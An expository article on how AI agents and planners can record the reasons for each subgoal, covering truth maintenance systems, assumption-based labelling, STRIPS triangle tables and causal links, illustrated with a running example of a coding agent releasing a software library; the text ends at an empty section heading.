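# Recording why each subgoal exists, so that an agent notices when the reason no longer holds

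## What a subgoal's justification is and how it goes stale

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. When a task is too large for a single action, the agent sets itself smaller goals, called subgoals. For example, to publish a program it may have to pass a review, and to pass the review it may have to replace a compromised key. A subgoal is worth pursuing only while it serves a larger goal, but agents store their subgoals and may keep pursuing them after the reason is gone. The reviewers might stop requiring a new key while the agent is still making one. One remedy is to store each subgoal together with its reason, and to check from time to time whether the reason still holds. Researchers have studied this idea in AI planning, logic and the philosophy of action, and more recently in work on agents built from language models.

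Sociologists described the pattern in people long before that. Merton (1938), in *Social Structure and Anomie*, wrote of groups where "activities originally conceived as instrumental are transmuted into ends in themselves". This is usually called goal displacement, and the standard example is an official who insists on a regulation whatever the situation. *Lost Purposes* (2007), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, contrasts a single person with an organisation. Someone who wants chocolate from the supermarket has to drive there, and so has to open the car door. If they learn that the chocolate is gone, they don't keep opening the door. In an organisation, though, somebody may be paid for each door opened, because the organisation can measure that. Yudkowsky argues that every link between an action and its purpose loses both information and incentive. A record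 of reasons can restore only the information, and the employee who is paid per door may already know that there is no chocolate.

### Terms and a running example

A top goal is one that someone gave the agent or that the agent holds for its own sake. A subgoal is a goal that the agent adopted because it expects achieving it to help achieve another goal, the parent. The same goal can be the child of one goal and the parent of another, as Yudkowsky (2001) points out in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. A justification is a recorded reason for a subgoal, made up of the parent, the belief that the subgoal helps achieve it, and the assumptions behind that belief. Treating beliefs as reasons for goals is well established in cognitive modelling. Castelfranchi (1996), in *Reasons*, traced how supporting beliefs guide a goal from when it arises until the agent satisfies it or gives it up.

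Take a coding agent whose top goal, T, is to release a software library by Friday. It has adopted four subgoals.

- S1, pass the security review, serves T.
- S2, replace the signing key (the secret code with which the project proves that a download is genuine), serves S1 because of belief B1, that the old key leaked.
- S3, set up a mirror site, has two justifications. Replacing the key takes the main site offline, so S2 calls for a mirror. Independently, belief B2 is that maintenance is due on Thursday, which would take the site down just before the release, so the mirror also serves T directly.
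- S4, negotiate hosting for the mirror, serves S3.

A justification chain is the sequence of justifications leading from a subgoal up to a top goal. S4 has two chains, one through S3, S2 and S1 to T, and a shorter one through S3 directly to T.

### When a subgoal is warranted

Write a justification for goal g as a triple (p, b, A), where p is the parent, b is the belief that achieving g helps achieve p, and A is the set of assumptions behind b. Let J(g) be the set of all justifications for g. Then g is warranted, written W(g), on this condition:

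W(g) holds if and only if g is a current top goal, or J(g) contains at least one (p, b, A) such that W(p) holds, b is true and every assumption in A is true.

The condition requires a subgoal's parent to be warranted too, so on its own it would let two subgoals justify each other. Suppose an agent keeps a test server running to host a monitoring tool, and keeps the monitoring tool running to watch the test server. Treating both as warranted is consistent with the condition. The chain of parents must therefore also be finite and end in a top goal.

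A justification is stale when at least one of its conditions no longer holds, or when the agent has found that a belief it rests on was never true. A subgoal is orphaned when the agent still pursues it although no valid chain of justifications links it to a current top goal. A subgoal can therefore lose one justification without being orphaned, as long as another still links it to a current top goal. Yudkowsky's 2001 design allows for this by letting a child goal serve several parents, which turns the hierarchy of goals into a network. Khan and Lespérance's *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change* instead assumes that each subgoal has a single parent, a restriction they intend to relax.

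The mirror site example shows why the number of reasons matters. Suppose B1 proves false because the leaked key belonged to a different project. S2 loses its only justification. S3 loses the justification that ran through S2 but is still justified by B2, so S4 is still justified too. An agent that deleted everything beneath S2 would lose a mirror that it needs on Thursday. Suppose the hosting company then cancels the maintenance. B2 is now false as well, and S3 has no justification left. If the agent carries on with S3 and S4, both are orphaned.

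| Goal | At the start | After B1 proves false | After the maintenance is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, release by Friday | top goal | top goal | top goal |
| S1, pass the review | warranted by T | warranted by T | warranted by T |
| S2, replace the key | warranted by S1 and B1 | no valid reason | no valid reason |
| S3, set up a mirror | warranted by S2, and by T and B2 | warranted by T and B2 | no valid reason |
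| S4, negotiate hosting | warranted by S3 | warranted by S3 | no valid reason |

The belief in S4's own justification is still true, because a mirror still needs a host. The failure is further up the chain. The news can also arrive in the other order. If the company had cancelled the maintenance first, S2 would still have justified S3 and S4 until the discovery about the key removed that justification too. A message about a leaked key would then have been the reason to stop negotiating hosting fees, and an agent without a record of the links would have little chance of seeing that. Truth maintenance systems are program components that do this kind of bookkeeping mechanically, recording the reasons for each item and withdrawing items whose reasons fail.

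The negotiation may even be going well, in which case an agent's usual checks would find nothing wrong. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) describes one such check for agents that operate websites. After each subgoal, a language model judges whether the recent actions brought about the intended result. The agent then moves on, retries, or replans if the subgoal has failed or led to a dead end. This check tests whether the subgoal has been achieved, while the warrant condition tests whether it is still worth achieving. A subgoal can pass either test and fail the other.

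An agent may have a fully warranted subgoal and still have good grounds to leave it alone. *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics* (Paglieri and Castelfranchi, 2006) lists beliefs that rule out a goal however good its purpose: that it is already satisfied, that it will come about by itself, or that it is impossible. The paper also lists beliefs about cost and about conflict with other goals.

The condition depends on what is true, but an agent can check only what it believes. If it never learns that the maintenance was cancelled, its records will still show S3 as warranted. An agent can also wrongly believe that a subgoal has lost its warrant, and a warrant that was lost can return. Shapiro and Brewka's *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* models an agent that drops a goal it believes impossible but may adopt it again on learning that it was mistaken. In the library example, if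 a later investigation finds that the old key leaked after all, S2 regains its warrant, and so do S3 and S4, which depend on it. An agent that had erased their justifications would have to work them out again.

### Why agents have old subgoals at all

An agent that recomputed its whole plan at every moment would have no old subgoals. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) sets out the ideal case. The agent has a utility U for each outcome o and a probability P(o | a) of each outcome given each action a. It scores every action by its expected utility,

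EU(a) = Σ U(o) · P(o | a), summed over all outcomes o,

and takes the action with the highest score. Let the outcomes be that a sick sister lives (utility 1) or dies (utility 0). If she lives with probability 0.9 given penicillin and 0.3 without it, the scores are 0.9 and 0.3, and the agent gives the penicillin. "Give penicillin" appears nowhere as a goal. If the agent comes to believe that penicillin makes her worse, the probabilities change, the scores change with them, and the next choice comes out differently, with nothing left over to clean up.

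Agents need subgoals because no real agent can do this sum over every possible course of action. Yudkowsky (2001) calls them "cached intermediate states between decisions and supergoals" (a supergoal is roughly a top goal) and gives an example that shows the risk of caching. Goal A has a net desirability of 14.81, and an event E with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A inherits 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If a change further up then lowers A's net desirability to 10.06, E's should fall to 8.35, but the agent keeps using 12.29 until it carries the change down to E. Yudkowsky names such delays as a source of out-of-date subgoals. Warrant as defined above is a coarse measure, because E still has a reason even though that reason has lost about a third of its weight.

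Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, explain why agents cannot avoid the risk of stale subgoals by thinking harder. An agent with unlimited resources might compute its best course at each instant. A real agent takes time to deliberate, and the longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change and undermine the assumptions it is using. It therefore needs reasonably stable plans, so that once it has decided to attend a meeting at one o'clock, it can think about how to get there and ignore options that would conflict with it. That same stability allows a plan to go out of date. An agent could avoid stale subgoals by reconsidering every decision whenever it learned something new, but it would then lose the benefit of having decided.

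In agents built on language models, the stored decisions may be mostly in text. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looked for an internal state that works as a goal and found that the models sustain one by frequently re-reading the part of the text that states the task, rather than forming it once and carrying it forward. If that holds for long-running agents too, a subgoal left in a task list or a file of notes could influence the model again each time the model reads it, whether or not the reason for it still holds.

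### How a justification fails

A subgoal's justification can fail because the agent has already achieved the parent goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common case in question answering, where an agent that must find and combine several pieces of evidence keeps searching the same topic after it has the key information. The paper classes this as goal drift, which it says appears when a temporary subgoal dominates the overall goal. Each further search is reasonable on its own but no longer brings the agent closer to the answer.

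The agent may instead have dropped the parent goal. In Khan and Lespérance's example, an agent wants always to be rich, adopts the goal of working hard in order to be rich, and adopts the goal of being energetic in order to work hard. If it gives up working hard, it should also give up being energetic but still want to be rich. Their logic ensures this by recording each subgoal together with its parent, as "rich and hard-working" and then "rich, hard-working and energetic". Dropping a goal removes every entry that implies it, which includes its subgoals but not its parents. The entries don't include the belief that hard work brings riches, so if the agent found that belief to be false, the rule for dropping goals would not by itself remove the subgoal of working hard. The parent can also change without disappearing. If T became a release to the company's own staff, who download from an internal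 server, the agent would still have a library to release on Friday but would not need a public mirror.

In other cases the supporting belief turns out to be false. Yudkowsky (2001) imagines a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that setting a sponge on fire makes it wet. The goal is not at fault, so only correcting the belief will stop the mind from setting the sponge on fire. The error in this example is in b itself. In B1 the error is in A, because replacing a leaked key would help the library get through the review, but this key never leaked.

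The condition is harder to apply when a better means appears. Bratman and colleagues describe an agent who has decided to read a certain book today and must choose between the library and the bookstore. Suppose she sets out to buy it and a colleague offers to lend her a copy. Buying the book would still work, so b remains true, and the parent stands. But she had also assumed that no better way was available, which people seldom write down, and that assumption has failed. Paglieri and Castelfranchi call the resulting relation between the two means superfluity. For the warrant condition to catch such cases, A must include the comparison between means, and the agent must keep some record of the options it turned down. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, built such a planner, which monitors the features of the world behind its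 decisions, including those that bear on alternatives it found but did not pursue.

Some subgoals never had a reason. Suppose the coding agent copied its task list from an earlier project, and the list includes translating the installation guide into German, which nobody wants for this library. J(g) is then empty and the condition fails immediately. Paglieri and Castelfranchi postulate that a cognitive agent cannot pursue a goal without grounds in its beliefs, but a program with a task list can. These subgoals are hard to detect because no event made them unjustified, so an agent that rechecks reasons only when a belief changes will never check them.

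They are also easy to confuse with subgoals that have a reason that was not passed on. *Lost Purposes* describes a swordsman who learned his art from someone else. He may not know why one parries at a given moment, and so may miss the exceptions. An agent that receives a subgoal from another agent without the justification is in the same position. It finds J(g) empty whether or not the subgoal has a reason. It needs to know which is true to decide whether to drop the subgoal or go back and ask, and the sender may be the only one who knows.

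## Truth maintenance systems: recording reasons and withdrawing what loses support

In the library example, we can easily work out by hand which subgoals survive each piece of news. An agent with hundreds of subgoals would need a program to do it, and such programs have existed since the 1970s. Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman built an early one into a system for analysing electronic circuits, where it recorded the facts behind each conclusion. Jon Doyle made this record-keeping a separate component that other reasoning programs could use. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) summarised the component in one page, and a full article followed in 1979. *A Beginner's Guide to Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Mason, 1992) treats all later work in the field as based on Doyle's system.

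The reasoning program reports each conclusion it draws and each goal it sets, with the reason for it, to the truth maintenance system. The system stores the reasons and works out which conclusions and goals they still support.

### Nodes, reasons and labels

The system keeps a node for each belief or goal and labels the node "in" when the recorded reasons support it and "out" when they don't. A node can be out without being false. If S2 is out, the agent has no current reason to replace the key, but it has not concluded that replacing the key would be a mistake.

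Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, writes a reason as

(I, O, c),

where I is a set of nodes called the inlist, O is a set called the outlist, and c is the consequent, the node that the reason supports. The reason is valid when every node in I is in and every node in O is out. A valid reason puts c in. Doyle's name for this form is a support-list reason. If both lists are empty the reason is always valid, and c is then a premise.

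A reason with an empty outlist is monotonic, so bringing more nodes in cannot invalidate it. A reason with something in its outlist is nonmonotonic, so it lets an agent assume something until it learns otherwise. In Mason's example, a program assumes that Opus can fly because Opus is a bird and nothing on record suggests that he can't, so it concludes that he will survive being pushed into the Grand Canyon. When the program learns that Opus is a penguin, the assumption goes out, and so does the conclusion that he will survive.

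A subgoal's justification (p, b, A) fits this form. The parent p and the belief b go in the inlist. For each assumption in A, the outlist of the belief's own reason holds the news that would defeat it. The library example then looks like this, if the other beliefs that link the goals are certain:

- T, release by Friday: ({}, {}, T)
- S1, pass the review: ({T}, {}, S1)
- S2, replace the key: ({S1, B1}, {}, S2)
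- S3, set up a mirror: ({S2}, {}, S3) and ({T, B2}, {}, S3)
- S4, negotiate hosting: ({S3}, {}, S4)
- B1, the old key leaked: ({}, {X1}, B1), where X1 is the finding that the leaked key belonged to another project
- B2, maintenance is due on Thursday: ({}, {X2}, B2), where X2 is the news that the maintenance is off

### Goals as nodes

A node in this scheme can stand for something other than a belief. Doyle lists desires, rules and procedures, and goals were part of the design from the beginning. *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning* (Doyle, 1976) traces what happens when someone asks a program whether there are any fallible Greeks. The program starts with the facts that Socrates is Greek, that Socrates and Turing are human, and that humans are fallible. It sets the goal of finding a fallible Greek, with subgoals of finding something fallible and finding something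 Greek. To find something fallible, it adopts the further subgoal of finding something human.

Each subgoal's reason is that its parent goal is in and the subgoal itself has not been satisfied, so a subgoal is in only while it is still needed and unfinished. For instance, the program looks for something fallible because the parent goal is in and the program has not yet found anything fallible. Once the program has established that Socrates is both fallible and Greek, it marks the main goal as satisfied. The main goal then goes out, and all the subgoals beneath it go out as a result, without a separate instruction to clean up.

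The conclusions that Socrates and Turing are fallible stay in, because the reasons for them contain only facts. De Kleer, Doyle and colleagues (1977), in *AMORD*, took the same approach in a rule-based language built on the truth maintenance system. In that language, a subgoal depends on its parent goal, but a fact that the program derives while pursuing a goal does not depend on that goal. The program's choice of goals therefore can't affect which facts it believes. In the library example, the agent may have learned the going price of hosting while pursuing S4, and it should keep that information even if it drops S4.

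In AMORD, a subgoal can also depend on the result of an earlier step. When a goal has two parts, one AMORD rule sets the second subgoal only after the first is solved, and includes that solution in the second subgoal's reason. Suppose the coding agent has picked a data centre for the mirror and now wants to configure the mirror for that data centre. If the choice no longer holds, the configuration subgoal should go out even though the agent still wants a mirror.

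### What happens when a reason changes

When the agent adds or removes a reason, the system relabels only the nodes that the change could affect. Suppose the agent learns that the leaked key belonged to another project. It adds the reason ({}, {}, X1), and X1 comes in. B1 has only one reason, and X1 is in that reason's outlist, so B1 goes out. S2 goes out with B1. S3 stays in because T and B2 still support it, and S4 stays in with it.

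Next the agent learns that the maintenance is off and adds ({}, {}, X2). B2 goes out, followed by S3 and S4.

If a later investigation finds that the old key did leak, the agent removes its reason for X1. X1 goes out, and B1, S2, S3 and S4 come back in, because the system kept their reasons while they were out.

| Event | B1 | B2 | S2 | S3 | S4 | What supports S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | in | in | in | in | in | S2, and separately T and B2 |
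| X1 comes in: wrong key | out | in | out | in | in | T and B2 |
| X2 comes in: maintenance off | out | out | out | out | out | nothing |
| X1 goes out: key did leak | in | out | in | in | in | S2 |

When a node has several valid reasons, the system picks one as its current support. If S3's current support is initially the pair T and B2, the system doesn't need to re-examine S3 after the discovery about the key. It still has to store the other reason. Doyle's 1976 proposal notes that some earlier programs recorded only one derivation for each fact. If the coding agent had recorded only the link to S2, it would have dropped the mirror after the first event.

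### Why circular support must not count

Stallman and Sussman found another reason to record every derivation. When their program stored only one for each fact, backtracking could leave facts supporting each other in a circle. Goals can also support each other in a circle. Suppose the agent is negotiating with a company that may host the mirror, and the company asks to see a working version before it quotes a price. The agent was already negotiating in order to have a mirror. Now it also has a reason to set up the mirror in order to negotiate, so it adds ({S4}, {}, S3), and S3 and S4 each appear in a reason for the other.

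The loop does no harm while S3 has independent support. After both the discovery about the key and the cancelled maintenance, S3 and S4 are each other's only remaining reason. A program that only counted remaining reasons would keep both. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) sketches, in an overview, a simple deletion procedure that would also keep both. It starts from the item to be deleted and follows the links forward, marking each item out, but stops at any item that has another justification. Here it would stop at S3 because of the justification from S4, and the agent would go on building a mirror to get a quote for hosting that mirror.

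Doyle's system requires well-founded support, his term for an argument that starts from premises or assumptions and is not circular. In the 1992 formulation, let R be the set of reasons and N the set of nodes labelled "in". The labelling is legal if two conditions hold.

1. If (I, O, c) is in R, every node in I is in N and no node in O is in N, then c is in N.
2. Every node n in N has a finite argument. This is a list of nodes ending in n, where each node has a reason in R whose inlist nodes all come earlier in the list and whose outlist nodes are all outside N.

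Before the maintenance was cancelled, the list T, B2, S3 was an argument for S3. Afterwards, any argument for S3 would need S4 earlier in the list, and S4 would need S3 earlier still, so no such argument exists. Condition 1 alone allows both goals to be in or both to be out. Condition 2 rules out both being in. It plays the same role for labels as the requirement of a finite chain ending in a top goal played for the test server and its monitoring tool.

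De Kleer and colleagues describe how the program finds such a labelling, and compare the process to garbage collection, in which a programming language reclaims memory that nothing uses any more. The program first collects every node whose current label depends on the change. When B2 goes out, these are S3 and S4. It then tries to label the collected nodes using only nodes that already have well-founded support, so S3 and S4 cannot support each other and both remain undetermined. In a loop of monotonic reasons like this one, Doyle's 1976 method labels all the undetermined nodes out. Finally, the program checks for contradictions and reports every change of label to the reasoning program, which has to act on it, because labelling S4 out does not by itself end a negotiation.

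Loops through outlists are more awkward, because they may have several legal labellings or none. If a node's only reason is that the node itself is out, no labelling works. Doyle wrote in 1976 that he had failed to construct a natural example of this. Mason gives an artificial one, a ring of three nodes that each depend on the next being out, and notes that the labelling algorithm would never finish. Two legal labellings are more likely in practice. Suppose the agent plans to host the mirror in Dublin unless it is using Frankfurt, and in Frankfurt unless it is using Dublin. Either choice is legal. Doyle designed the system to choose the labelling closest to the current one, although he says it only approximates this because the closest labelling is hard to compute quickly. The agent would then usually keep the city it had already chosen.

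### Tracing a contradiction to its source

In the example so far, somebody told the agent that its belief about the key was wrong. An agent may instead find that two of its beliefs conflict and have to decide which to give up. The simplest method, chronological backtracking, undoes the most recent choice and tries again. Shapiro describes a program that has accepted a hundred assertions when the next one reveals a contradiction. The program would withdraw the hundredth and test again, then the ninety-ninth, and so on until the contradiction disappeared, even if most of the withdrawn assertions had nothing to do with it.

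*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) measures the waste in chronological backtracking on a small puzzle with three variables, x, y and z, each equal to 0 or 1. Testing a combination requires one very large calculation per variable, so trying all eight combinations takes 24. Chronological backtracking needs 14, and eight of those are easy to avoid. When a contradiction arises because x and y are both 0, the program changes z first because z was its last choice, even though changing z can't help. It also repeats calculations whose results it has thrown away.

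Dependency-directed backtracking uses the recorded reasons to find the assumptions that produced a contradiction, and gives up one of them. Suppose the coding agent finds a log, L, showing that the project's key never left its vault. It records L as a premise and tells the system that L and B1 contradict each other. The system traces the contradiction to its only assumption, B1, which is an assumption because its reason has X1 in the outlist. To defeat B1, the system gives X1 a new reason, ({L}, {}, X1). X1 comes in, B1 goes out, and S2 goes out as before. The agent may have made a dozen other assumptions since it first believed that the key had leaked, and they all stay in place. If the agent later learns that the log was forged and removes its reason for L, X1 goes out and B1 comes back in.

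The backtracker never removes premises. If a contradiction depends only on premises and monotonic reasons, the system leaves it in place. An agent that had stored B1 as a premise would have kept both the log and the belief that the key had leaked, and would have gone on replacing the key. Backtracking can withdraw the beliefs behind a subgoal only if the agent stores them as assumptions.

The agent may also have several assumptions it could give up. If it was only assuming that the log was complete, it could drop that assumption and keep B1. Doyle's backtracker considers only assumptions that do not depend on other assumptions, but more than one may remain. Mason calls the choice arbitrary and warns that the same contradiction may arise again in another way. Shapiro describes a system that shows all the candidates to the user and lets them decide. The choice can matter a great deal for an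 agent's subgoals, since giving up B1 removes the reason for replacing the key and giving up the assumption about the log does not.

### De Kleer's assumption-based version

Doyle's system works with one set of labels at a time. De Kleer found this a serious restriction in programs that diagnose faulty circuits, which benefit from comparing several incompatible explanations of the fault. His assumption-based system therefore replaces the labels "in" and "out" with a list of the assumptions on which each node ultimately depends.

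An environment is a set of assumptions, and a node's label is now a set of environments, each of which is enough to derive the node. The system keeps labels minimal by dropping any environment that contains a smaller one in the same label. It also keeps a list of nogoods, which are sets of assumptions that lead to a contradiction, and drops any environment that contains one. To compute a node's label, the system goes through each reason for the node, takes one environment from the label of each node in the reason's inlist, and forms their union. It does this for every combination of environments, then applies the two rules to the results.

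For the library example, let t be the assumption that the release is still wanted, and let b1 and b2 be the assumptions behind B1 and B2. T and S1 have the label {{t}}. S2 needs S1 and B1, so its label is {{t, b1}}. S3 gets one environment through S2 and another through T and B2:

label of S3 = {{t, b1}, {t, b2}}.

S4 depends on S3 and has the same label. The loop between them needs no special treatment, because S3 already has every environment that S4 would pass back to it. De Kleer shows that an environment passed around any loop comes back either unchanged or larger, so it never adds anything to a minimal label. If neither goal had received an environment from outside the loop, both labels would have stayed empty.

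Combining labels can also show that a goal depends on less than it seems to. Suppose a fifth subgoal, S5, is to warn users that downloads will move to the mirror while the key is being replaced. S5 needs both S2 and S3, and combining their labels gives {t, b1} and {t, b1, b2}. The second set contains the first, so S5 has the label {{t, b1}} and doesn't depend on whether there is any maintenance on Thursday.

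To find which goals hold, the agent compares their labels with its current assumptions. These start as {t, b1, b2} and become {t, b2} after the discovery about the key. S2's only environment is no longer contained in this set, but one of S3's is, so S2 fails and S3 holds. Once the maintenance is off, only {t} remains and both fail. If the old key turns out to have leaked after all, the set becomes {t, b1} and both hold again. The labels stay the same throughout. S3's label also gives advance warning, because after the discovery about the key it shows that the mirror depends on b2 alone. An agent that can recheck only a few beliefs could use this to choose which ones.

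If b1 conflicts with v, the assumption that the vault's log is complete, the system records {b1, v} as a nogood and stops combining the two. S2 still holds under {t, b1}, so the agent can plan for both possibilities until it knows which assumption is wrong.

| Task | Doyle's system | De Kleer's system |
|---|---|---|
| Add a reason | relabel the nodes it affects | recompute sets of assumptions for the nodes it affects |
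| Change an assumption | relabel the nodes it affects | compare existing labels with the new assumptions |
| Find the assumptions behind a subgoal | trace its reasons back | read its label |
| Compare two sets of assumptions | switch from one to the other | examine both at once |

Removing a reason outright takes a lot of computation in de Kleer's system, especially if the reason led to a contradiction. The system may then have to delete a nogood, restore more specific ones that the nogood had made redundant, and revise labels throughout the network. De Kleer recommends giving any reason that might be withdrawn its own extra assumption, so that the agent can withdraw the reason by rejecting the assumption. An agent that expects to change its mind should instead leave the assumption out of its current assumptions. In the library example, recording {b1} as a nogood would empty S2's label, and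 restoring the label after the later investigation would be slow. Leaving b1 out of the current assumptions also leaves S2 without support, and is easy to reverse.

### What the bookkeeping costs

According to Doyle's 1992 paper, an update with monotonic reasons takes time at most cubic in the number of beliefs that the reasons mention, and typically much less. A network of a hundred beliefs would then take about a million elementary steps in the worst case, which is trivial for a computer. With nonmonotonic reasons, an update in a typical system can take exponential time. Doyle gives these figures in reply to belief-revision theorists who thought that tracking reasons wasn't worth the effort.

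The exponential running time comes from searching for a labelling. Checking a proposed labelling takes only cubic time, even with nonmonotonic reasons, according to *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance* (Doyle, 1983). Doyle had already noted in his 1976 proposal that finding a satisfactory assignment of labels is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. He was not worried, because all the loops he knew of were monotonic. The library example has outlists but no loops through them, so the system can label it without search.

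De Kleer's version has a different worst case. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, so a label could in principle become very large. De Kleer considers the system practical even with a thousand assumptions, because it stores only minimal environments and because it is hard to construct a problem that forces it to consider every possible environment. But when Mason's group built a similar system for interpreting signals, it "ran like a snail", even though the chains of inference were only about ten steps long and few facts had more than one justification. A profile showed that the program was spending most of its time on dependency records, and it became fast enough after the group simplified them.

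Mason concludes that an assumption-based system puts a program at a disadvantage if it needs only one or a few solutions. De Kleer largely agrees, because he designed his version to find all solutions and making it find fewer takes extra work. An agent carrying out a single plan is usually closer to the one-solution case, so Doyle's design looks like the better default, with de Kleer's labels for the few subgoals that depend on doubtful beliefs. Either kind of system can also do less work by not updating everything. Doyle and Wellman's *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities* proposes revising parts of a plan only where the expected benefit justifies it.

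### What the labels leave out

A truth maintenance system has only the dependencies that the reasoning program gives it. If the coding agent never recorded that Thursday's maintenance was a reason for the mirror, S3 would go out as soon as the agent learned about the key. If it had entered S3 as a premise, perhaps because a mirror seemed useful, S3 would stay in whatever happened to the key, the maintenance or the release. In both cases the labels would be correct for the recorded reasons, but the agent would do the wrong thing.

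The system also does not use the meaning of its nodes. In Doyle's design, "the key leaked" and "the key did not leak" can both be in at once, and the system does nothing about it unless the reasoning program declares that they conflict. By 1983 Doyle preferred the name "reason maintenance system", which he called less deceptive because the system does not maintain the truth of beliefs or even their logical consistency. Like the warrant condition, the labels do not reflect how strong a reason is, so S3 would stay in even if the maintenance shrank to ten minutes.

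The reasoning program must also recognise when two items are the same. De Kleer warns that many of the advantages disappear if the program creates a new node each time it derives something, even something it already has. Recognising duplicates is difficult for an agent that writes its goals in ordinary language, because "set up a mirror site" and "arrange a backup for downloads" may be the same subgoal. If only the first is linked to the maintenance, it will be withdrawn when the maintenance is cancelled, but the agent may continue with the second.

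## How planners record and monitor the reasons for each step

A planner is a program that works out a sequence of steps leading to a goal. It adds each step to bring about something the plan needs, so it already has many of the reasons that a truth maintenance system could use. If it outputs only the list of steps, whoever carries out the plan can't tell which steps still matter. Some planners therefore store the reasons along with the steps, and a few use them to decide what to monitor as the world changes.

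### Triangle tables

STRIPS was a planner for a Stanford Research Institute robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. For each kind of action, it had a list of preconditions (what must be true before the action), an add list (what the action makes true) and a delete list (what it makes false). STRIPS worked backwards from the goal. If the goal was not yet true, it looked for an action whose add list would help, and made that action's preconditions its next subgoal.

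Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, stored each finished plan in a triangle table. They wanted PLANEX, the program that carried out the plans, to be able to tell a step's important effects from its side effects and find out why the plan needed the important ones. Each step has a column and a row in the table. The column lists what the step makes true, until a later step undoes it. The row lists the facts from earlier steps that still hold when the step begins, and marks those its preconditions rely on. An extra column on the left lists the facts true at the start that the plan uses. A last row lists the facts from the steps that still hold when the plan ends, and marks those the goal relies on.

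The library example can be written as a small triangle table if each subgoal is one step and the agent takes them in the order S4, S3, S2, S1. The agent needs a host to set up the mirror, and it can replace the key only while a mirror is running. It needs a secure key to pass the review. The release needs a passed review and working downloads.

| Row | True at the start | Added by S4 | Added by S3 | Added by S2 | Added by S1 |
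|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, negotiate hosting | | | | | |
| S3, set up a mirror | | host agreed (needed) | | | |
| S2, replace the key | | host agreed | mirror running (needed); downloads assured | | |
| S1, pass the review | | host agreed | mirror running; downloads assured | key secure (needed) | |
| T, release by Friday | | host agreed | mirror running; downloads assured (needed) | key secure | review passed (needed) |

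A step's column shows its purpose. The column for S3 has two needed entries, one each in the rows for S2 and T, and these are the two reasons for the mirror.

Suppose the agent learns that its key never leaked. "Key secure" then belongs in the column of facts that were true at the start. The column for S2 no longer has a needed entry, so S2 is unnecessary. Deleting S2 deletes its row, which held one of the two needs for S3. S3 stays because the release still needs it to assure downloads. If the hosting company then cancels the maintenance, downloads are assured from the start as well. The column for S3 then has no needed entry, and once the row for S3 is deleted, the column for S4 has none either.

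Fikes and colleagues used this procedure to reuse parts of old plans. In their example, STRIPS has a stored plan of seven steps but needs only two of its effects, one from step 2 and one from step 6. Step 7 contributes to neither, so the program removes the marks from its row. It then checks the columns from right to left, so that it reaches each step before the steps that prepared for it. If a column has no marks, the program deletes that step and clears its row before moving on. It deletes step 4, then step 3, which had prepared for step 7, and then step 1, which had prepared for step 4. Steps 2, 5 and 6 remain.

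The 1972 paper reports tests of the stored plans on five problems in sequence. In the third problem, the robot had to go from one room to another through a room between them, and STRIPS reused an earlier plan with the box-pushing steps edited out. Planning took 6 minutes 34 seconds, compared with 7 minutes 3 seconds from scratch. On the fourth problem, the time fell from 14 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 37 seconds, and STRIPS could solve the fifth only by using stored plans. These times measure the benefit of reuse as a whole, not of the editing alone.

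PLANEX used the same table while the robot was moving. Each step has a block in the table that runs from that step's row down to the bottom and covers only the columns for earlier steps and the starting facts. If every needed entry in the block is true, the robot can begin at that step and skip the earlier ones. PLANEX checked the goal's row first and worked backwards until it found a block whose needed entries were all true. The robot then performed that step, and PLANEX checked again. PLANEX stopped if the goal's row was already satisfied, and called STRIPS for a new plan if no block was satisfied.

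After both pieces of news in the library example, the block for S1 requires only that the key is secure and downloads are assured. Both conditions hold, so PLANEX would go straight to the review. With only the discovery about the key, it would negotiate hosting, set up the mirror and then skip to the review without replacing the key.

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described an earlier version of PLANEX, designed to carry out only the part of a plan that the task required. The 1972 version also caught some of the planner's own mistakes. STRIPS occasionally produced a pair of steps in which the second exactly undid the first. PLANEX skipped both because it checked which steps the rest of the plan needed. Checking only for changes would have missed them, since they had never had a purpose. *Triangle Tables* (Nilsson, 1985) later proposed extending the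 format into a general language for programming robots.

### Causal links

A triangle table assumes that the steps are in a fixed order. A causal link records the same kind of connection without one. It is a triple

(s, p, w),

which means that step s makes condition p true for step w. Polyak and Tate (1998), in *Rationale in planning*, review how planners came to record such links. An early version appeared in Nonlin, a planner that Austin Tate built in the 1970s. It could record, for instance, that scaffolding had to be up at step 6 of a building plan and that step 4 put it up. The links for the library example are:

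- (S4, host agreed, S3)
- (S3, mirror running, S2)
- (S3, downloads assured, T)
- (S2, key secure, S1)
- (S1, review passed, T)

A step with no outgoing link is unnecessary. When the key turns out to be secure already, S1 no longer needs S2 to secure it, so the fourth link, from S2 to S1, is removed. S2 then has no outgoing link. Deleting S2 also removes the link from S3 to S2, but S3 keeps its link to T.

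The agent can repeat this test until every remaining step has an outgoing link. It doesn't need a truth maintenance system's precautions against circular support, because a step has to come before any step that uses its result. Every link therefore points forward in time, and two steps can't support each other. Goals have no such order, so S3 and S4 could each become the reason for the other in the hosting negotiation.

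A causal link also records how long its condition must stay true. Suppose the coding agent plans to shut down any server that nobody is using. The mirror may have no visitors before Thursday, so the clean-up could shut it down. Because of the link from S3 to T, the planner must schedule the clean-up before the mirror goes up or after the release. If the agent deletes that link because the maintenance is cancelled, it should also stop protecting the mirror. Otherwise it would keep an idle server running because the plan still rules out shutting it down.

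### Causes, dependencies and decisions

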